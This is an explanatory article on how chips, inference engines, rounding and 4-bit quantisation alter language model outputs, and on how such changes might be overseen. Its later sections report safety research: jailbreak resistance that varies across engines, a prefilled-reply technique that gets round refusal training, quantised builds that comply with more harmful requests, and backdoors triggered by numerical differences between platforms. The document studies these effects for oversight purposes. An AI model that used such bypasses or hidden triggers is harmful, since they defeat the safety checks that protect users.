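# Hardware-level optimisation of AI systems and the oversight of changes below the software layer

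## The layers beneath an AI model

Hardware-level optimisation of an AI system means changing the chips that run a model, or the software written for those chips, so that the model answers faster or uses less electricity. Engineers can often do this without changing the model itself. The model's behaviour may still change, because it produces every word through arithmetic carried out on a chip. Oversight of such changes means knowing when one has happened, checking whether the model still behaves as it did in testing, and reversing the change if it does not. Relevant research is spread across numerical computing, chip design, hardware security and product-safety law.

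### The stack

The top layer consists of the model's code and its weights. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, produced by training, and the code specifies how to combine them with an input. To run, the model needs an inference engine, the software that loads a trained model and produces its output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 such engines as of January 2026, including 121 that users can run on their own machines. An engine converts the model into a form it can use, manages memory, and makes calls to the hardware through what *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) terms a backend adapter.

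Compilers and kernels sit below the engine. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator (a chip made for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a GPU or Google's TPU). A compiler turns the operations in the model's code into instructions for a particular chip. Fitting a new model to a chip takes so much work at this level that *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) proposes giving the job to AI agents. But replacing one kernel with another can be very easy. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) describes a tool that puts a faster kernel into vLLM or SGLang, two widely used engines, without changing the engine's code.

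A number format sets how many bits represent each number. It involves several layers because the weights, kernels and circuits must all be compatible with it. FP16 uses 16 bits per number, while the newer MXFP4 uses four, plus one scaling factor for each block of numbers.

Firmware, the code stored on a device to start and manage it, lies beneath the operating system. It sets clock speeds and voltages, for instance. The circuits below it do the adding and multiplying. The lowest layer is the physical device, which is one particular chip with its memory, power supply and any manufacturing defects.

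| Layer | Example of a change | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model code and weights | Further training | Model developer, or anyone who has downloaded the weights |
| Inference engine | A new default setting | Engine's maintainers, model developer, cloud operator |
| Compiler and kernels | A faster matrix multiplication | Chip designer, engine's maintainers, model developer |
| Number format | Going from 16 bits per weight to four | Whoever prepares the model for a chip |
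| Firmware | New power-management code | Chip designer writes it, cloud operator installs it |
| Circuits | A smaller multiplier | Chip designer, before manufacture |
| Physical device | Swapping a faulty chip | Cloud operator |

### One token through the stack

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I went to the", which could continue with "market" or "beach".

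The engine first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an identification number. The model's code then looks up a list of numbers for each token among the weights. These are the first activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing an input. From there the activations pass through the model's layers, dozens of them in a large model, and most of the work in each is matrix multiplication. If x is a list of activations and W a table of weights, each new number is a sum of products:

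yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

When n is in the thousands, a kernel splits this sum among many circuits that work at the same time, then adds the partial results. Two kernels may split the sum differently, and because the chip rounds as it goes, their totals may differ very slightly.

The system processes the prompt in one go, a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. It stores some results for earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefill needs a lot of computation, while decode spends more of its time waiting for memory, as OpenAI explains in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

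At the end of its computation, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so if "market" gets 14.2 and "beach" gets 14.1, "market" is about 1.1 times as likely as "beach". An engine can pick a token at random according to these probabilities, or it can use greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. Greedy decoding would pick "market" here, but if something lower in the stack raised the logit for "beach" by a little more than 0.1, it would pick "beach" instead. The engine adds the chosen token to the text, and the model uses the longer text to score the next one, so an answer that continues from "beach" may end up having little in common with one that continues from "market".

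Exact ties also occur, because 16-bit numbers are coarse. Near 14, FP16 values are 1/128 apart. Pape and colleagues found that PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, settles a tie by taking the token with the lowest identification number. In an engine called LMDeploy, one kernel's choice was arbitrary because it depended on the timing of parallel parts of the chip. When Pape and colleagues patched the kernel to follow PyTorch's rule, one model's accuracy on a 198-question science test fell by 3.54 percentage points, a net loss of seven correct answers. The patch made little or no difference for other models and tests.

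All this makes up a cognitive architecture, which here means the arrangement of computation by which a system takes in, stores and processes information and chooses an action. In cognitive science the term has long meant a program modelled on human thought, such as Soar, in which if-then rules act on a working memory and a decision loop picks the next step. Sumers and colleagues apply that idea to agents built around language models, treating the model as one component among several. The sense used here is wider and also includes whatever carries out the computation. Most hardware tuning aims to run the same arrangement faster without changing it, and engineers have to measure whether it succeeds.

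### How a chip is made, and who decides

A chip starts as a specification of what it should do, how fast and on how much power. Engineers then write register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes the circuit as stores of bits and the logic that moves data between them on each clock tick. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the remaining steps. Synthesis software converts the RTL into logic gates. Other tools lay out the circuit elements on the chip's surface and route the connections between them. The designers then make sure that signals arrive in time, the circuit does what it should, and a factory can make it. They go through each stage several times, trading speed against power and area.

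Tape-out is when the designers send the finished design to the factory, called a foundry. The foundry runs its own checks, adjusts the design to suit its process, and produces the chips. After that, nobody can change the circuits unless the designers built in a way to do so. Any other correction or improvement requires a new version of the silicon, known as a stepping.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an accelerator for inference, meaning that it runs finished models and does not train new ones. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-industry conference, OpenAI had the concept in late 2024, froze the RTL (the code describing the chip's logic) in 2025, taped out (sent the final design for manufacture) late that year and had its coding system Codex running on the chip in early 2026. Going from first RTL to tape-out took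 about nine months. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, put the older norm at 18 months to two years in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. The article also mentions a second stepping, or revision of the chip, that reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first.

OpenAI designed the chip. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, Celestica contributed the boards and racks, and Microsoft is among the partners whose data centres will house the systems. TSMC makes the chip, using its 3-nanometre process according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Most chip design software comes from three other companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

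Usually, though, a developer rents Nvidia chips from a cloud operator. The developer chooses the weights and generally the engine, and can write its own kernels. Nvidia designs the circuits and writes the firmware. The cloud operator decides when to install firmware updates and which physical chip runs each job, and it doesn't have to tell the developer about either unless their contract requires it.

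More AI developers are now designing their own chips or planning to. Google has its TPUs, Amazon and Microsoft have their own designs, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants to build a chip too, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports. OpenAI will keep using Nvidia and AMD hardware alongside Jalapeño, so the same model may well run on different makers' chips for different users.

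### Two senses of "below the software layer"

Strictly, only firmware and silicon lie below software. Compilers and kernels are software, and number-format choices are decisions that software carries out. People who worry about changes beneath a model often include these too, with good reason, because they are specific to a chip, they change often, and checking that the weights file is intact will not reveal changes to them. From here on, "hardware-specific software" means the compilers, kernels and format choices that fit a model to a chip, and "lower layers" means that software together with firmware and silicon.

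The distinction matters because much of the measured evidence concerns the wide sense. The Pape study, for example, ran five models on five engines and on a reference implementation, always with 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and a single Nvidia H100 chip. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a small reasoning model scored 78.47% on the reference implementation and 61.87% on an engine called Ollama. The 16.6-point gap was the largest found on the H100. Much of it had nothing to do with hardware in either sense, because Ollama was adding an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt and penalising repeated words by default. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67.

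With the settings aligned, kernels, caching and similar optimisations still caused differences, which ranged from negligible to several points and had no consistent direction. The choice of engine also changed the same small model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) by 8.9 points. However, Ollama's defaults had harmed this model most, so the kernels may not account for the whole change.

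When the team repeated its comparison on a different Nvidia chip, the L40, the engines again differed by up to 17.2 points, and the team concluded that the software caused the gap, not the particular GPU. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because both chips come from the same maker and the experiment was designed to compare engines. It gives little idea of how a firmware update or a redesigned multiplier would affect a model's answers, and measurements of those effects are much scarcer.

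### Three kinds of change

An operator can run the same weights on different hardware. OpenAI did so in August 2026 with GPT-OSS 120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and reported about 1.9 times as much peak throughput per kilowatt on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's GB200. Such a move still changes the software around the weights, since OpenAI says each new model family needs new kernels on the chip. The published figures cover speed and power, but not whether the two machines gave the same answers.

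Engineers also commonly alter a model's weights to suit the hardware. The usual method is quantisation, which stores or computes the model's numbers in fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory and can run on the chip's faster low-precision circuits. This changes the model itself, if only slightly, and comparing the original and quantised weight files would reveal this.

Developers can also change the hardware to suit the model. Ho said OpenAI optimised Jalapeño's design around the kernels, memory movement, networking and serving patterns that matter most for its models. AI systems now do part of this redesign. OpenAI reports that one of its models rewrote circuits, some of which AMD has already sent for manufacture.

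Real deployments often combine these changes. When OpenAI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño, the weights were in the four-bit MXFP4 format, and both the kernels and the chip were new. If the answers had differed from those of a 16-bit version on an older GPU, that comparison alone could not have shown which change was responsible. Identifying the cause would have required changing one thing at a time, as Pape and colleagues did with engines.

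### Governing through chips and overseeing chips

Much of the policy debate about AI hardware concerns access to chips and has little to do with how they affect a model's answers. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, so a government that controls who may buy them gains some control over who can build such models. American export controls on advanced chips rest on this reasoning, as do proposals for chips that would report their location.

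Overseeing changes to chips is different from controlling their export. The overseer inspects the chip and the code closest to it to find out whether a model that passed its safety tests on one set of hardware still behaves the same way on another. A country could have strict export controls but no rule about a firmware update in one of its own data centres. Some tools may serve both purposes, though. For example, attestation produces a signed report of a device's firmware and configuration at startup. An export inspector could use this report to check that a chip's usage limits are still in place, and a safety tester could use it to check that the firmware is the version the model was tested on.

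## How a chip's arithmetic alters a model's output

### Rounding and the order of addition

AI chips do most of their arithmetic on floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fixed number of significant digits. The chip rounds off whatever doesn't fit. BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, keeps 8 significant bits. FP16 keeps 11 but covers a narrower range of sizes. FP32 keeps 24 and uses twice as much memory as either.

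With only 8 significant bits, the next BF16 number after 256 is 258. There is no 257. If a chip working in BF16 adds 1 to 256, the exact answer lies halfway between two available numbers, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last bit is zero, which here is 256. The grouping of a sum can therefore change its total:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Using more bits per number makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He added eight 64-bit numbers in 10,000 random orders. The numbers cancel out exactly, so the total should always have been zero, but the additions produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

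Real chips usually avoid errors as crude as the one with 256 by adding up a long sum in FP32 and rounding it to 16 bits afterwards. But the FP32 total still depends slightly on the order of addition, and the final rounding can magnify the difference. Suppose one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003. Rounding to BF16 turns the first into 256 and the second into 258. Few sums land so close to a boundary, but a model computes a great many sums for every token.

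### From a rounding error to a different text

These small differences carry through the model from layer to layer. Pape and colleagues compared the activations of different inference engines at every layer boundary and found that the differences built up gradually rather than coming from any single layer. In some cases, they grew large enough to change which next token was most likely.

In the earlier example, "market" had a logit of 14.2 and "beach" had one of 14.1. BF16 numbers near 14 are 1/16 apart, so the two logits round to 14.1875 and 14.125, which are one step apart. If rounding errors earlier in the computation lower "market" by a step and raise "beach" by a step, the two swap places and greedy decoding picks "beach".

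*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real flip of this kind. Two runs of one model on the same question produced identical text up to a certain word. For that word, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In the other, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

Most tokens are not such close contests. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, worked out which ones are at risk. If only two tokens are in the running, with logits z₁ and z₂, the first has probability

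p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

A small change in the gap between the logits changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. When p is 50%, widening the gap by 0.05 raises it to about 51.2%. When p is 99%, the same change raises it only to 99.05%. This fits the measurements, in which logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. A token that completes a half-written word usually has a probability near 1, so rounding will hardly ever make the model pick a different one.

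Even so, a long answer offers many chances for a flip. If each token has a 0.0005 chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in 2,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. For an answer of 200 tokens it is about 10%. The rate of 0.0005 is only an illustration, and real flips cluster where two tokens are nearly tied. But the sum shows why the problem is worst for reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Some flips hardly matter, as when "that" replaces "the". After others the model sets off on another line of reasoning and arrives at another answer.

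### Why the order changes

If you run the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a GPU, you get the same result each time, down to the last bit. Some kernels add results from thousands of parallel circuits in whatever order they finish, but an ordinary language model doesn't need any of these kernels to produce text. People often attribute differences in a model's output between runs to this varying order of addition, and Yuan and colleagues describe the problem in roughly this way. Thinking Machines quotes their description and argues that it misses the main cause.

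The number of requests that a server processes together, known as the batch size, varies. A large batch contains enough separate sums for each core (a group of circuits on the chip) to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end, which changes the order of addition.

A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request stays the same, bit for bit, whatever the size of the batch. Standard kernels generally aren't. In one demonstration, multiplying a row of numbers by a table, first on its own and then as one of 2,048 rows, gave results for that row that differed by as much as 1,669. This gap is less dramatic than it sounds, because the numbers run from −1,000 to 1,000 and each result is a sum of 4,096 products. Users can't control how many other people are using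 the server, so the variation looks random to them, even though the server would give identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests. Servers built on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

The number and type of GPUs also affect the order in which a system adds numbers. When an operator divides a model among several GPUs, each one computes part of a sum and the system then adds the parts together, so using four GPUs instead of two changes how the numbers are grouped. The type of GPU matters because kernels divide their work into blocks that suit a particular chip's circuits and memory. Moving a model to a different chip therefore often changes the order of addition, even if nobody intended it to.

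Thinking Machines tested how much this changes the text. It gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times under greedy decoding, using the standard version of the vLLM engine, and got 80 different answers. All of them were the same for the first 102 tokens. The company then wrote batch-invariant versions of the three operations that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from earlier tokens) and a normalisation step that keeps activations at a steady scale. With these versions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

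The remedy slows the model down, because the kernels can no longer divide the work in the fastest way for each batch size. In a trial with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The remedy also guarantees repeatable results only on one kind of machine. Another GPU or software version may give a different result, though it will give that result every time. Anyone auditing a provider by recomputing its answers would therefore need to match the hardware and software as well as the weights.

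### How much the hardware set-up changes the score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on maths and programming problems with greedy decoding. They tested all 12 combinations of GPU type (Nvidia's A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32), each in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

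The best-known result, "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. It comes from one reasoning model running in BF16 on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the variation amounts to fewer than three problems. A model with an even chance of solving each of 30 problems would show a standard deviation of about 9.1 points from luck alone. The same reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points on a set of 500 maths problems and between about 1 and 2.5 points on the programming tests.

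The 9,000-token difference in length is also a standard deviation, calculated for each AIME problem and then averaged. Both reasoning models showed it, and it is very large given that the experiment capped answers at 32,768 tokens. For the two ordinary models, the figures were about 210 and 120 tokens. This variation in length probably matters more than the accuracy figure to researchers who compare how concisely reasoning models think.

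FP32 removed nearly all of the variation. The standard deviation of accuracy fell to zero on AIME'24 and stayed below 0.8 points on every other test. On the 500-problem set, almost every answer differed somewhere among the 12 set-ups in BF16, compared with only a few per cent in FP32. The order of addition still changed between set-ups, but the rounding errors were so small that they rarely changed which of two nearly tied tokens the model chose.

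Running everything in FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each matrix multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, but the chip still does all its arithmetic in FP32, the slower format.

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition, so they make a model's output exactly repeatable on one machine but do not guarantee the same output on another. LayerCast computes in FP32, which leaves the order free but reduces its effect on the output. FP32 helped keep outputs consistent across two types of Nvidia GPU, so it looks more useful to someone worried about a change of hardware, although the evidence comes only from Nvidia chips and fairly small models.

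Operators choose inference engines for speed, and much of that speed comes from rearranging work, which also makes the arithmetic vary. Pape and colleagues found that the engine SGLang produced 137 tokens a second with a 30-billion-parameter model, while their reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library, produced about 12 on the same GPU.

### Nvidia and Huawei chips

Fu and colleagues extended the measurements to a second chipmaker. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran each of ten questions from a general-knowledge test 50 times, alongside other randomly chosen questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step until the texts diverged.

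About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The amount of variation was almost the same on all four chips, and similar across the different models and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could therefore estimate a model's exposure to this variation from a single run, by counting how many of its tokens had middling probabilities.

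The study found that the chips were similar in how much each one's results scatter around its own average, but it did not test whether the averages agree. Results from the Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip could each vary by 1% while the same token had an average probability of 50% on one and 53% on the other. A difference between averages is more important to an overseer, since it would persist after the model moved from one chip to the other.

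The two studies also appear to contradict each other about batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. They may just have measured different things. Yuan and colleagues held the batch size fixed and compared different types and numbers of GPU, whereas Fu and colleagues used one GPU and varied the other prompts in the batch. Neither result seems solid enough to support a rule about which batch size is safest.

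### Is it the chip or the engine?

Pape and colleagues ran models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and tested them on maths, science, factual questions and programming. They processed one prompt at a time to rule out the batch effects described above.

Across the 20 pairings of a model with a test, the median gap between the best and worst engine was about 3.3 points, well below the largest gap of 16.6. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 on school maths, the gap was 0.09 points. In 19 of 20 comparisons, changing the engine left the models ranked in the same order as on the reference. The exception involved two models whose scores were already close.

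The model behind the 16.6-point gap was DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which Yuan and colleagues also used for their headline result. Pape and colleagues ran it on the same maths test, GSM8K, on an L40 as well as the H100:

| Engine | Accuracy on H100 (%) | Accuracy on L40 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 78.01 | −0.46 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 | 0 |
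| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 | −0.23 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 | −0.16 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 | +0.68 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 | +0.22 |

Changing the GPU moved the score by 0.68 points at most, far less than changing the engine did. The pattern was much the same for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score changed by at most about one point between GPUs. The team concluded from these figures that the software was responsible.

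Most of the difference between the engines' scores has causes other than rounding. Ollama's default settings explain much of its low score. LMDeploy had been adding a hidden start-of-text marker to the prompt, and it scored 78.24% once the team removed the marker. Every engine except Ollama was then within a quarter of a percentage point of the reference.

Arithmetic had some effect on other tests. One cause is prefix caching, in which an engine reuses earlier work when several prompts start the same way. This splits the processing of a prompt into different pieces, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Switching off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, the 198-question science test, by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp. Switching off CUDA graphs, a feature that launches many GPU operations together, raised or lowered GPQA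 scores by up to 1.52 points.

Given these results, anyone who claims that a chip has changed a model's behaviour should at least have used the same engine version, settings, number format and exact prompt tokens on both machines. Published work often doesn't give enough detail to check this. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that had run models locally without sharing any code, and only 36% of them named the engine. If the new chip needs its own kernels, even a careful comparison can't separate the effect of the circuits from that of the kernels.

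The L40 result also shows why inspectors need to check more than whether the GPU has changed. Nearly all of the variation in the table came from the choice of engine, which any operator can change in an afternoon.

### Bias or scatter

The danger of these differences depends partly on whether they push a model in one direction, such as towards complying with harmful requests, or merely scatter its answers. The evidence so far suggests that rounding mostly scatters them. The numerical effects in the Pape study had no consistent direction, and the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured on AIME'24 is about as large as chance would produce. Engine defaults, however, can introduce a bias. Ollama's penalty on repeated words hurt reasoning because it made the model less likely to repeat itself when its working required it.

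The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by up to 8.9 points across engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the same attacks consistently on all of them. The team traced causes only on the maths and science tests, so it is unclear how much of the DeepSeek variation, if any, comes from rounding.

Averaging over repeated runs often doesn't help under greedy decoding. Most of the engines in Pape and colleagues' study gave exactly the same score with all 12 random seeds, so rerunning them would not show how rounding affects the score. Repetition does help with random sampling. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers to AIME'24 and compared average scores across six set-ups. In BF16, the standard deviation of these averages for the DeepSeek model was 1.72 points with 16 runs per average and 0.37 points with 64. Some of the remaining variation comes from random sampling, since the standard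 deviation after 64 runs was higher in the more precise FP32 format, at 0.74 points.

Averaging over more runs does not remove a bias. When Pape and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to random sampling, the gaps between engines stayed almost the same size, so more runs would only have made the estimates of those gaps more precise.

An average score can also stay the same while many individual answers change, because an answer that goes from right to wrong offsets one that goes from wrong to right. On GSM8K, Ollama and the reference gave different answers to 27% of the questions, while their scores differed by only 16.6 points. This kind of disagreement is the churn described in the section on storing a model in fewer bits, as distinct from a shift in the overall rate.

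Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, found the same thing in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. On some questions, an 8-bit version of a model gave one wrong answer and the 16-bit versions gave another. Both answers count as wrong, so the accuracy figures don't show the difference. Changing the GPU barely affected accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning (a standard deviation of about 0.1 points) but had a larger effect on a programming test (2.2 points).

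An unchanged refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence in safety testing than it looks. A model could refuse 98% of harmful requests on both the old and the new hardware and still answer a particular request on one that it refused on the other. The overall risk is about the same if the requests it answers are equally harmful, but the refusal rate is the wrong measure if one of them is much worse than the rest.

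Attackers can also exploit rounding differences deliberately. Pape and colleagues point to two security studies from 2026 in which attackers used numerical differences between platforms or kernels only as a trigger for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model.

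## Storing a model in fewer bits

The errors described so far arise while a chip adds numbers, and they depend on the order of addition. Quantisation rounds the weights once, before the model runs, so its errors are the same for every prompt. They are also much larger. Rounding to BF16 changes a number by at most 0.4%. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured an error of about 9% in a typical table of weights after rounding to four bits.

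### Why chips reward small numbers

To produce one token for one user, a chip generally has to read all of the model's weights from memory. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second needs 5.3 milliseconds to read them, so it can't produce more than about 190 tokens a second. At 4.5 bits each (four bits plus a share of the scaling factors), the weights fill 4.5 gigabytes, and the limit rises to about 670 tokens a second. A server that handles many users together gains less, because each reading of the weights already serves every user. But smaller weights leave room for a larger KV cache, so the server can handle more users.

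Shorter numbers save electricity too, because the processor fetches fewer bits from outside memory, and fetching a number from there takes far more energy than multiplying it. They also need smaller circuits. A simple multiplier for two 8-bit whole numbers combines 64 one-bit products, while one for two 4-bit numbers combines 16, so a designer can fit several narrow multipliers in the space of a wide one.

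| Format | How it represents a number | Examples of chips with circuits for it |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | Whole number from −128 to 127, times a scale | Nvidia A100 and H100 |
| INT4 | Whole number from −8 to 7, times a scale | Nvidia A100, but not the H100 |
| FP8 | 8-bit floating-point number | Nvidia H100 and Blackwell, AMD MI300 |
| MXFP4 | 4-bit floating-point number, with one scale per 32 numbers | Nvidia Blackwell, AMD MI350 |
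| NVFP4 | 4-bit floating-point number, with one finer scale per 16 numbers | Nvidia Blackwell |

A chip can store numbers in a format that it has no arithmetic circuits for. A build is a model's weights as converted and compiled for one chip and one number format. Many 4-bit builds keep their activations at 16 bits, and a kernel expands each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying. These builds read less data from memory but still do their arithmetic at 16 bits.

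### Rounding to sixteen values

The simplest method divides each weight w by a scale s, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies by s again:

w' = s · round(w/s)

With a scale of s = 0.1, the weights 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04 round to 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0. Four bits allow sixteen values, here from −0.8 to 0.7. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would have to be about ten times larger, and the other three weights would round to 0. To limit this loss, quantisation software gives each small group of weights its own scale. Kaya's main format used groups of 64 weights and stored 32 extra bits per group, so a "4-bit" build of this kind takes 4.5 bits per weight.

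Suppose these four weights are multiplied by the activations 1, 2, 1 and 3. The products sum to 0.73 with the original weights and 0.6 with the rounded ones. Most of the error comes from the last weight, which is tiny but is multiplied by the largest activation.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) protects weights that multiply large activations. It runs sample text through the model to find which activations tend to be large, scales up the corresponding weights before rounding, and scales the activations down to match. If AWQ multiplied a weight of 0.04 by four, the result, 0.16, would round to 0.2. Dividing by four again gives 0.05, which is much closer to the original than 0, the result of rounding without scaling.

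GPTQ, another common method, also uses sample text, but it corrects errors as it goes. In the example, it might start by rounding 0.04 to 0, which lowers the sum by 0.12. To make up for this it raises the second weight from 0.12 to 0.18, which then rounds to 0.2 and overshoots by 0.04. The first weight drops to 0.66 and rounds back to 0.7, so the overshoot remains. Finally the third weight goes from −0.33 to −0.37 and rounds to −0.4. The sum is now 0.7, closer to 0.73 than plain rounding got, although two of the weights are further from their original values. (The real method spreads each correction over all the weights it has yet to round.)

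Before scaling, MXFP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and its scale must be a power of two. With a scale of 0.125, the four weights become 0.75, 0.125, −0.375 and 0.0625, which changes the sum again, to 0.81. MXFP4 raises the weights that plain rounding lowered and lowers those it raised.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that all these methods try to keep the model's output numbers close to the originals. None of them checks whether the model still refuses requests it used to refuse. AWQ and GPTQ also depend on the sample text, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared sample texts as well as methods in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*.

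### Shift and churn

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer tested, often made by someone else with a single command. Kaya examined whether such copies still refuse the same requests. The study compared three small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each with its own quantised builds, on the same prompts and using greedy decoding.

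The test had two settings. In the "free start", the model received 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya had held back for the final test, and it began its own reply. In the "forced start", it received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. Starting the reply for the model is a known way round safety training, because whether a model refuses depends mostly on its first few tokens. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each reply complied with the prompt.

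Kaya first measured how often the judge's labels change when nothing important about the model has changed. Running the same 16-bit weights twice produced identical text. An 8-bit build, which is nearly as accurate as the original, matched the 16-bit text exactly on only 8% of forced-start prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 35% for Llama and 7% for Qwen3-4B. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the forced-start prompts, respectively. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points, which is within the range of chance. Kaya used this 8-bit comparison as the study's null, the amount of change to expect from a harmless disturbance.

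The shift between two builds is the change in the rate of a behaviour on the same prompts. Churn is the share of prompts on which the two builds get different labels. If b prompts go from refusal to compliance, c go the other way, and there are n prompts in all, then

shift = (b − c)/n

churn = (b + c)/n

In the free start, 4-bit Llama began complying with 13 jailbreaks that the original had refused, and stopped complying with 54. Its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, a shift of −10.3 points, with churn of about 17%. If quantisation had no overall effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur less than once in a million trials. The 8-bit build shifted by only −1.3 points. In the forced start, the 4-bit build's labels changed on 104 prompts, half in each direction, so churn was 18.5% and the shift was zero.

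Qwen2.5-3B showed the opposite pattern. Its 4-bit build produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%, when the beginning of its reply was supplied, but showed no clear shift when it wrote the whole reply itself. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand, without seeing which build had produced each reply. Those labels gave a shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33). The judge had missed many harmful replies, largely because the experiment cut replies off after 128 tokens and the judge tended not to count a reply that had only begun to comply. The shift was in the same direction under both methods.

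Llama's 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks (15.2%, up from 9.5%). This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that Llama's apparent improvement came from refusing jailbreak-style phrasing more often, not from recognising harm better.

### The same amount of error in a different pattern

Kaya used fake rounding errors to test whether any disturbance of this size would make Llama refuse more and Qwen2.5-3B comply more. If W is a table of original weights and E is the error that rounding adds to it, the quantised table is W + E. One build used W − E, which reverses the sign of the real error. Three others shuffled the entries of E within each group, and three more replaced E with random noise. All seven disturbed the weights by the same amount as real rounding does.

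The six shuffled and random builds shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 0.4 points on average and Llama by −1.1. Individual builds shifted the models in both directions, with a range of −7.3 to +6.5 points for Llama. The mirror image reversed the sign of both effects, to −3.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +3.7 for Llama. Kaya also scaled the real error, which shifted Llama by −5.8 points at half size, −10.7 at full size and −17.8 at double size.

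A simple approximation would produce this pattern. Suppose each weight has a sensitivity g, meaning how much compliance rises when that weight rises slightly. Then, for errors scaled by a,

shift ≈ a · (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + … )

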